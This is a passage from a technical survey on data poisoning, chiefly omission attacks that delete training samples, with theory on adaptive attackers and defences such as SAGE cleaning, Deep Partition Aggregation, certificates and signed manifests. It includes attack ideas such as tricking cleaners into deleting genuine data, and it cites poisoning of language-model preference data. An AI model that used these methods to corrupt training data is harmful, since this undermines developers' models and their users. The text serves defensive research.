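where D is the honest distribution, E is any distribution the attacker likes, and η is the attacker's share. In subtractive contamination, the attacker picks an event that has a probability of at least 1 − η under D and discards everything outside it. The learner then receives samples from D conditioned on that event.

Suppose D is a stream of car reviews, and 10% of them mention the brakes. The table shows how far an attacker with η = 5% can move that share, along with the general formulas for an event of probability p. If a formula gives a result below 0 or above 1, the attacker can reach 0 or 1, respectively.

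| Operation | Lowest | Highest | Range from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | (1 − η)p | (1 − η)p + η | 9.5% to 14.5% |
| Omission | (p − η)/(1 − η) | p/(1 − η) | 5.3% to 10.5% |
| Replacement | p − η | p + η | 5% to 15% |

Omission is better at making content rarer than at making it more common, and the reverse is true of addition. Omission can nearly halve the share of reviews that mention the brakes, but can raise it by only half a percentage point. The difference between the two operations is greater for rarer content. If only 4% of reviews mentioned the brakes, omission could remove all of them, while addition could only dilute them to 3.8%. If no reviews mentioned the brakes, addition could raise the share to 5%, while omission would leave it at zero.

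All this holds for fairly rare events. Raising an event's share lowers the share of its opposite, so the pattern reverses for events with a share above 50%. Omission can raise a 90% share to 94.7%, but addition can raise it only to 90.5%.

A very large budget also makes omission better at creating. The curator in the last section, who kept 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs, could multiply the share of any uncommon kind of pair by up to 29.6. A pattern found in 1% of the collection could then make up almost 30% of the published subset.

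Omission and addition can each undo the other. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) defines the cost of an omission as the cost of the addition that would undo it. In the example, omitting 5% of the contaminated stream brings the share of brake reviews back from 14.5% to 10%, provided that whoever does it can tell which reviews to omit.

### Whether it helps to see the data

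An attacker who contaminates the distribution must choose a plan before anyone draws the training data. Theorists call this attacker oblivious, and call one who sees the sample first adaptive. An oblivious attacker can still omit examples by content, with a rule such as "drop every review that mentions the brakes", and is therefore stronger than the data-oblivious attacker described at the start, who had to delete by position.

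An adaptive attacker, who sees the sample, can have far more influence on a badly designed algorithm than an oblivious attacker, who doesn't. Blanc, Lange and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that checks whether the number of heads in a series of coin tosses is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 tosses, the answer is yes about 1% of the time, and an oblivious attacker can hardly change that. An adaptive attacker can get a yes every time by counting the heads and omitting at most 99 of them.

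A better algorithm might remove this advantage. Blanc and colleagues proved that the advantage is negligible for statistical-query algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the data, not individual samples. This holds for addition, omission and replacement. For addition, they also showed that any other algorithm can be protected by collecting a larger dataset, which the attacker may corrupt, and running the algorithm on a small random part of it. The attacker can't tailor the corruption to that part without knowing which points it will contain. They left open whether any algorithm can also be protected against omission.

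Blanc and Valiant have since answered it for all these operations. If an algorithm withstands an oblivious attacker with n samples, it withstands the adaptive one, up to a small probability ε, when it runs on n samples drawn at random from

m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴)

Here d is the number of things the attacker can turn a given sample into. For omission, d is 2, since the attacker either keeps a sample or deletes it. For addition, d depends on how many different samples are possible, and Blanc and Valiant prove that this method can't avoid some dependence of that kind. Omission is easier to guard against in this respect.

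With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, however, the formula for this guarantee gives about 480 billion samples for omission, before multiplying by an unstated constant. Fewer may be enough in practice, but Blanc and Valiant show that some tasks need many more samples against an adaptive attacker. One such task is estimating how many different values a source can produce when all are equally likely.

Suppose the set contains a million values and the learner draws 5,000 times. On average, about 12.5 pairs of draws will match, and the learner can estimate the size of the set from the number of matches. An oblivious attacker who omits 5% of the distribution can raise that average to at most 13.2. An adaptive attacker can find the repeats and omit about a dozen draws, or 0.25% of the sample, which leaves no matches and makes the set look far larger than it is. If the source might have up to M values, the learner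 needs roughly √M samples against the oblivious attacker and roughly M against the adaptive one.

Other tasks show hardly any gap. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), deciding which of two known distributions produced the data takes a comparable number of samples in both cases, after a slight adjustment to the budget. This holds for addition, omission and replacement.

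These results bear on Deng and colleagues' argument that keeping training data secret can be a useful defence. They studied LASSO, a regression method that selects a few relevant features and ignores the rest, and proved that attackers who inject samples are stronger if they have seen the training set. In some of their experiments, an attacker who knew 20% of the data did little better than one who knew none. Blanc and colleagues reply that LASSO would also withstand the better-informed attacker if it ran on a random part of a larger dataset. Secrecy is therefore most useful to a victim who can't collect much more data.

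### When omission does more harm than addition

Omitting samples can be a stronger attack than adding them. In distribution learning, the learner estimates which distribution in a known class produced its samples. The class is robustly learnable if, given enough data, the error stays within a constant multiple of the attacker's share η. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) showed that every class learnable from clean data is robustly learnable when an oblivious attacker adds samples, but some are not when the attacker omits them.

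Omitting data can prevent learning in some cases where adding data can't. Suppose each distribution in a class occasionally produces a special sample that identifies it, and the other samples are too varied to identify it on their own. If the special sample is rarer than η, the fraction of samples the attacker can omit, the attacker can remove every copy of it. An attacker who adds data can plant false special samples but can't remove the real one, so the learner still has a short list of candidates that includes the right distribution and can test each against the rest of the data.

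The advantage of omission disappears once the attacker can see the sample. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that some learnable classes then become unlearnable under addition too. Their adding attacker inserts the points that an omitting attacker would have deleted from a sample of another distribution, so that the learner can't tell the two distributions apart.

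This doesn't contradict the general equivalence, because the class that Lechner and colleagues use has infinitely many possible samples, and for addition the overhead of the equivalence grows with that number. They call their problem somewhat contrived, so it is better evidence that this can happen than that it is typical.

### How fast the budget may grow

An instance-targeted attack tries to change one chosen prediction rather than distort a distribution. Gao and colleagues studied such attacks, assuming that some rule in the learner's class labels everything correctly. They proved that any class that is learnable without an attack remains learnable as long as the budget b grows more slowly than the number of samples n. With enough data, the share of test inputs that an attacker could make the learner misclassify becomes arbitrarily small.

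The learner in the proof splits the data into about √(bn) groups, trains a model on each and takes a vote. If the attacker can't reorder the data, a changed sample affects only one group. The table shows the result for b = √n, the cap that Barash and colleagues set for omission.

| Samples | Budget | Groups | Samples in each | Groups the attacker can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10% |
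| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 | about 32 | 3.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% |

As the dataset grows, each model gets more data and the attacker can affect a smaller share of the models. An attacker who omits up to √n samples therefore can't defeat every learner on most targets. This is compatible with the theorem of Barash and colleagues, which covers only targets with enough data of the wrong class nearby, and those may be few.

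The result shows that a robust learner exists, but not that the learners people use are robust. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, more accurate learners such as convolutional neural networks tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They suggest that an attacker can more easily cause an error on one input when the model fits its training data closely.

Learning can fail if the budget grows in proportion to the dataset, however small the proportion. Gao and colleagues prove this with points on two circles, one directly above the other, with the origin halfway between them. Points on the upper circle are labeled +1 and points on the lower circle −1, so a horizontal plane through the origin separates the classes.

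The attacker takes a short arc centred on the target and the diametrically opposite arc on the other circle, and flips every label in both. With a budget of 3% of the data, each arc can contain 1%, so the attacker flips about 2%. A tilted plane through the origin now fits the data perfectly. The poisoned data is indistinguishable from clean data labelled by that plane, so any learner that reliably learns planes from clean data must mislabel the target. The attacker can do this to nearly every point on the circles.

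An attacker who knows the target can do much more damage. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the nasty-noise model, some learner keeps its error roughly proportional to the share of data the attacker corrupts. Corrupting one sample in a thousand would then be tolerable for many purposes. But an attacker who can tailor the same budget to each test input can push the error close to 100%.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, found a way around that impossibility, at a price. If the attacker can replace a share η of the data, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is

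Θ(η · d)

where d is now the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The Θ means that the true value lies between two constant multiples of ηd. For planes through the origin in three dimensions, d is 3.

Their learner also takes a vote, but it keeps the groups at about 1/(7η) samples however much data it has. Its error therefore never falls to zero, even without an attack. The impossibility proof applies only to learners that keep getting more accurate on clean data, so a learner can avoid the result by giving up some of that accuracy.

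The proof guarantees an error of at most 42ηd, while the matching lower bound is about ηd/32. For planes with d = 3 and one sample in 10,000 replaced, these bounds are 1.26% and 0.0009%. Hanneke and colleagues didn't try to tighten the constants. With 1% of the data replaced, the upper bound for the same planes exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The upper bound is also of little use for large neural networks, whose VC dimension grows with the number of parameters.

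The attacker can do more damage when no rule in the class is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues show that for any deterministic learner, there is a data distribution on which the attacker can raise the error to at least about twice that of the best rule.

### The same results for omission alone

Most of these theorems concern replacement or label flipping, so they may not all hold for an attacker who can only omit data. Gao and colleagues' positive result does hold, because they extend it to AddRem_b, which includes pure omission. The learner must assign samples to groups by content rather than position. Otherwise, deleting one sample near the start would shift every later sample and could change many groups.

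The impossibility proof for label flipping doesn't extend to omission. If the attacker omits the two arcs instead of flipping their labels, the tilted and horizontal planes both fit the remaining data perfectly, so the data don't favor the tilted plane, which is the wrong one.

A little label noise is enough to restore the impossibility. Suppose 5% of the labels on both circles are wrong at random, and the attacker omits only the correctly labelled points in the two arcs, about 1.9% of the data. Every point left in the arcs has the wrong label, while correct labels still dominate elsewhere, so the tilted plane makes slightly fewer errors than any other plane. By the same argument as in the theorem of Barash and colleagues, omission alone can then defeat any learner that reliably comes close enough to the best plane. This works on nearly every target, but only where some points were already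 mislabelled by accident in the attacker's favour.

The lower-bound proof of Hanneke and colleagues also works when the attacker can only omit data. It uses d points that the class can label in any way. All but one are rare, each with probability η/2. When the target is a rare point, the attacker's budget is usually large enough to relabel every copy of it in the training set. Omitting the copies works just as well, because the learner cannot infer the missing label from the other points and can only guess. By direct calculation, the error under omission alone is at least η(d − 1)/8. The upper bound should also carry over if the learner groups samples by content. In the worst case, omission and replacement therefore force errors of the same order, although they may differ by a large constant factor.

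Omission can do far more damage if the attacker may also alter the test input, which is called evasion. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) combines evasion with poisoning that only removes training samples. The share removed can be tiny, for instance 1/k¹⁰ for data with k dimensions. The omission makes the learner get a small region of inputs wrong. In some high-dimensional spaces, nearly every input lies a relatively short distance from any such region, so the attacker can move almost any test input into it. The error then approaches 100%, mostly because of the evasion.

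Omission also cannot make the true rule conflict with the training data when the labels are correct and that rule is in the learner's class. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that guarantee a prediction is right, rather than merely unchanged by the attack. If the attacker may have corrupted a share η of the data, the learner has to consider every rule that misclassifies at most that share of the samples, and can be sure of a label only where all those rules agree.

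If an attacker only omits samples, the true rule still fits every sample that remains, so the learner can discard any rule that makes even one error. If all the perfectly fitting rules give the target the same label, that label is correct, no matter how many samples the attacker has omitted. In the two-circles example, the horizontal and tilted planes both fit the remaining samples but give the target different labels, so a careful learner would decline to answer. An attacker who adds or relabels samples can make every perfectly fitting rule give the target the same wrong label.

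## Which defences cover which operation

A victim can clean the data, train in a way that tolerates some tampering, or compare the data with a trusted record. These defences cover different operations, and cleaning has the clearest gap in coverage.

### Cleaning the data

Data cleaning, or sanitization, cannot detect pure omission because every remaining sample is genuine. SALVE avoids this problem by examining the dataset as a whole.

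Cleaning can work well against altered samples. *SAGE* starts from a small set of images that an expert has checked. On CIFAR-10, this set held two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a different dataset turns every image into a list of features. SAGE then scores each unchecked image by the share of poisons among the checked images, weighted by their similarity to it, and deletes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

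The tests used three attacks on single predictions, each with 500 altered images. SAGE removed 769 to 995 images on average, including more than 480 of the 500 poisons in every setting. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. The table compares SAGE with other cleaners against gradient matching, with pixel changes of up to 16.

| Cleaner | Images removed | Poisons among them | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy afterwards |
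|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE was by far the most precise, but the last two columns are hard to interpret. Deep k-NN, which deletes images whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours, removed only 225 of the 50,000 images and left 461 poisons in place, yet accuracy fell by almost five percentage points and the attack nearly stopped working. Such a small deletion can hardly explain either change, so the models trained after cleaning probably differed from the undefended ones in some other way. That difference may also account for part of SAGE's success here. SAGE's results in transfer learning are more convincing. It cut the success rate of the bullseye polytope attack from at least 95% to zero, and accuracy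 fell by less than one percentage point.

SAGE did less well against clean-label backdoors, where the trigger still worked on 13% to 46% of test images. It also depends on which clean images the expert has checked. When these weren't spread evenly across the classes, SAGE deleted roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

Data cleaning also has to withstand attackers who plan for it, as *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) argued for attackers who add samples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six data-level defences for language models, in some cases with a defender who knew the exact attack and its target, and concluded that poisoning can survive them. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), the attacker poisoned malware detectors with valid program files that resembled normal training samples, and most defences barely changed the attack's success rate.

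### Cleaning removes genuine data too

A victim who cleans a dataset omits some genuine samples. SAGE deleted between 272 and 506 clean images from CIFAR-10, more than the 223 that Barash and colleagues' square-root cap would allow an attacker to omit. Nobody chose those images to change a particular prediction, so losing them should do much less harm than a targeted omission of the same size.

Other cleaners delete more. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters collections of captioned images by removing examples that several measures of suspicion rank near the top. Across 19 attack configurations, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. At those rates, filtering a collection of 100,000 pairs, 1% of them poisoned, would remove 984 poisoned pairs and about 5,350 genuine ones. The method also removes examples from collections that contain no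 poison.

Spectral signatures, an older data-cleaning method, always deletes a fixed share of the data, which was 15% in the tests in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024). A victim who already suspects which input is the target can delete less data. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) used the target to guide deletions and generally removed less than 0.2% of the clean data.

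An attacker who cannot delete training samples might exploit these mistakes to make the victim delete them. The attacker could plant a few crude poisons that an inspector is sure to catch and that resemble the genuine photographs closest to the target. Once the inspector has marked the poisons, a cleaner like SAGE would give those genuine photographs high scores and delete them, as a nearest-neighbour omission attack would.

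Tests of attacks that make clean images look poisoned are hard to find. *SAGE* discusses attackers who disguise their poisons as clean images or make the poisons more varied, but not this kind of attack. It leaves all testing against adaptive attackers to future work.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that doesn't try to find the poisons. Like the learner in Gao and colleagues' proof, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, which limits the effect of any one sample. It has three steps:

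1. The victim sorts the training samples into k separate parts. A hash function h turns each sample into a number, and the remainder after dividing that number by k determines the part.
2. The victim trains one model on each part.
3. The k models vote on each test input, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

The hash depends only on the sample, so adding or deleting one sample never moves another into a different part. One insertion or deletion therefore changes the contents of one part and at most one vote. Levine and Feizi also put the samples in each part into a standard order and fix the random seed, so the order in which the data arrive has no effect.

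If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction can't change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The gap is divided by two because a vote that switches sides takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. (With more than two classes, the victim does this calculation for every rival and uses the smallest result.)

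If 150 models vote for the winner and 60 for the runner-up, the certificate covers (150 − 60)/2 = 45 insertions or deletions, in any combination, ignoring ties. After 45 models switch their votes from the winner to the runner-up, each has 105 votes, and one more switch would change the prediction.

A modification is a deletion followed by an insertion. The altered sample may have a different hash from the original, in which case the modification can affect two parts, the one the sample leaves and the one it joins. The same vote therefore certifies only 22 modifications, which use up 44 of the 45 changes. The figure can be higher for label flips, because Levine and Feizi's hash for images was the sum of the pixel values, which ignores the label. A relabelled image therefore stays in its part and can change only one vote.

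DPA covers omission and addition equally, which few defences do. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), DPA's certificate also holds for backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

### Label flips and the cost in accuracy

If the attacker can only flip labels, the victim can trust the images. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case sorts all the images by their pixel values and assigns them to the parts in turn. Flipping a label then never moves an image to another part, so the vote of 150 to 60 certifies 45 flips. Every model can also learn features from all the images without their labels, and needs the labels of its own part only for the final step.

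The variant does not protect against omission, because deleting one image can move many others into different parts and also changes the data from which every model learned its features.

Each model is trained with only a fraction of the labels, so accuracy falls as the number of parts grows. The last column of the table gives the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

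| Dataset | Changes allowed | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | Insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and deletions | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and deletions | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |
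| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 50 | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 250 | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |

With k parts, the certificate cannot exceed k/2, so a large certificate requires many parts. But splitting CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts leaves each model with about 50 training images, or five per class. Without shared features, the models are then so inaccurate that the ensemble misclassifies most test images.

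The value of the guarantee against omission therefore depends on the task. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the square-root cap allows 244 omissions, and DPA certifies at least half of the test digits against more than twice that number. On CIFAR-10, the cap allows 223 omissions, but DPA certifies half of the test images against only 9. Those 9 changes cover only four altered images, because each alteration counts as a deletion and an insertion. Gradient matching altered 500 images in the tests of SAGE.

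Some of this weakness may be unavoidable. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), DPA comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness for large datasets if its models learn from as few samples as possible, but this rests on an unproved conjecture. The approach also works poorly on some data, such as networks of linked records, where labels and links are scarce. When *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applied it to such networks against an attacker who could change both labels and links, the data could be split into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions were safe from even one change.

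Voting often does better than the worst case that a certificate describes. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) trained 20 copies of a small language model, OLMo-1B, on separate parts of a preference dataset. An attacker who manipulated 10% of the whole dataset succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model, but at most 3% of the time against the 20 models voting on each word or piece of a word. By the k/2 limit, 20 parts could certify no more than ten changes, so the certificate can't explain this result. Voting was less effective in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, where DPA with five parts still let the attack succeed 77% of the time against one malware detector.

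DPA's certificates are cautious because they assume that a single change to a part can change its model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many label flips each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote eight to two. The standard certificate covers three flips. If changing the vote of any one of the eight takes 20 flips, an attacker who must change four votes needs 80, so the prediction is safe from 79.

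On CIFAR-10, this method with ten parts certified up to 26.5% more label flips for the median test image than the standard method with 1,000 parts. The main results cover only label flips and idealized, infinitely wide networks, for which the calculation is exact. The same reasoning should extend to deletions, given a certificate for how many deletions each model can withstand.

### Certificates for a single model

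*Abstract Gradient Training* provides certificates of that kind without an ensemble. As a single model trains, it keeps a range for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could reach under any allowed change to the data. If every combination of values in the final ranges gives the same prediction, no allowed change can alter that prediction.

The ranges widen by different amounts for different operations. Suppose a batch of five training samples gives one parameter the gradients 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which average 4. An attacker who deletes one sample can only move the average to between 2.5 (by deleting the 10) and 4.75 (by deleting the 1). An attacker who replaces a sample could introduce a gradient of any size, so the method has to clip gradients, here to between −10 and 10. The average can then be anywhere from 0 to 5.8.

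When *Abstract Gradient Training* compared the operations on a synthetic dataset of 3,000 points, removal produced the tightest certificates. This is because the gradient of a deleted sample is known, while the method must assume the worst case for a new or altered one. The framework covers pure addition only as part of replacement.

The method can handle networks with several convolutional layers, but the larger experiments trained only the final layer or layers. One of these experiments predicted steering angles from road images, and another classified retinal scans. Both covered altered features or labels, but not the removal of training data. The certificates also assume that the starting parameters, the training settings and the order of the data stay fixed.

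On label flips in MNIST, DPA always gave stronger guarantees than *Abstract Gradient Training*. However, *Abstract Gradient Training* took seconds, while the paper estimates that DPA with 3,000 models would take about 20 hours. The ranges that *Abstract Gradient Training* computes are especially loose when there are many classes, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that they can become useless within a few training steps.

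*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness by putting the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test into one optimization problem. This problem is a mixed-integer program, meaning that some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as the 0 or 1 that records whether the attacker changes a sample. Solving it yields both the most damaging attack and a proof that no attack does more damage.

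This is feasible only for very small problems. The models had a single linear layer and were trained on 80 to 320 samples. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. For larger budgets it still gave a valid bound, and earlier methods certified nothing on these datasets.

The exact method covers altered features, flipped labels and replacement, but not addition or removal alone. *Abstract Gradient Training* had already expressed removal as constraints of the same type, so an exact certificate for removal seems feasible for equally small models.

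### Comparing the data with a record

Counting the samples can reveal a pure omission or a pure addition, but not modification or replacement.

A manifest is more informative. It lists a hash of every record, of the kind a provider could use to check deletion requests. The hash must cover the label as well as the features, or a flipped label would go unnoticed. Comparing the stored data with the manifest then distinguishes the operations:

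- After an addition, a record has a hash that isn't on the list.
- After an omission, a hash on the list has no matching record.
- After a modification or a replacement, both happen at once.

An attacker who can edit the data may be able to edit the manifest too. The owner can guard against this with a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. At 32 bytes per hash, a manifest for 400 million images takes up only 12.8 gigabytes. A hash can't restore a missing record, so the owner also needs a backup.

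Manifests work less well for datasets that consist of web addresses. If an attacker buys an expired domain and serves a different image, the victim can detect the change by checking the image's hash, and discard it. But the original is lost too, so the check turns a replacement into an omission. If the attacker withholds the image instead, the victim can't tell this from an ordinary dead link.

Deletion requests cause a similar problem. When a provider grants a request to erase a record, it must sign a new manifest without that record. If the request was part of an attack, the new manifest certifies the omission, and only the checks on such requests discussed earlier could have stopped the attack.

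A manifest describes the stored data, but whoever trains the model could still skip some of it. A proof of training data is meant to show that a particular model came from a particular dataset. In one design, the trainer commits in advance to the order of the samples and saves the model's parameters at regular intervals. A verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each and checks that the results match the saved parameters. The verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences between computers, and too much tolerance could hide a missing sample.

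A verifier that checks only some intervals can also miss an omission. Suppose training has 1,000 intervals, the verifier repeats 50, and the trainer has skipped samples in 20. The verifier then has about a 35% chance of missing all 20. If training goes through the data ten times and the trainer skips the same samples each time, up to 200 of the 1,000 intervals are affected, and the chance can fall to about 1 in 100,000. Proofs of this kind therefore offer less protection to a model that sees each document only once.

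### Data withheld before the record exists

None of these checks can detect data that the attacker withheld before anyone made the manifest. The manifest accurately lists what the victim received, every later comparison succeeds, and a proof of training correctly shows that the model was trained on everything listed. The partner who withholds documents from a joint legal model would pass all of these checks, as would a curator who publishes only a chosen subset of preference pairs.

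The record has to be made before the attacker intervenes. Each contributor could sign a manifest when creating the data, or number the entries in sequence so that gaps are visible, but this doesn't help if the contributor is the attacker. In that case, the victim can only compare the data with an outside source, such as an official register of statutes or a separate crawl of the same websites.

DPA still offers some protection here because its certificate covers removed samples as well as added ones. If the vote on the data the victim received is 150 to 60, restoring up to 45 withheld samples would not change the prediction. The victim doesn't need to know which samples are missing, only that there are no more than 45. A certificate of this size would not help against the curator, who left out 715,000 samples.

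A removal certificate from *Abstract Gradient Training*, if computed after the omission, covers only the loss of further samples. To find out what would happen if the missing samples came back, the victim needs a certificate against addition. The removal certificate is useful to someone who holds the full dataset and wants to know which predictions would survive later deletions.

The table shows which operations each defence covers. "Replacement only" means the certificate covers the operation as part of a replacement but has no separate class for it.

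| Defence | Addition | Label flipping | Feature modification | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Finds some poisons | Finds labels that disagree with similar samples | SAGE found over 96% of poisons on CIFAR-10 | Finds nothing and may delete more genuine data |
| DPA | Certified, one change each | Certified, up to two changes each | Certified, up to two changes each | Certified, one change each, even if withheld before collection |
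| DPA variant for label flips | No | Certified, one change each | No | No |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues | No | Certified, often with fewer parts | No | No |
| *Abstract Gradient Training* | Replacement only | Certified | Certified | Certified for later deletions from the data in hand |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Replacement only | Exact, for tiny models | Exact, for tiny models | Replacement only |
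| Record count | Detected | Missed | Missed | Detected if the count came first |
| Signed manifest | Detected | Detected if the hash covers labels | Detected | Detected if the manifest came first |
| Proof of training data | Detects unlisted data used in training | Detects labels changed during training | Detects samples changed during training | Detects listed data skipped in training |
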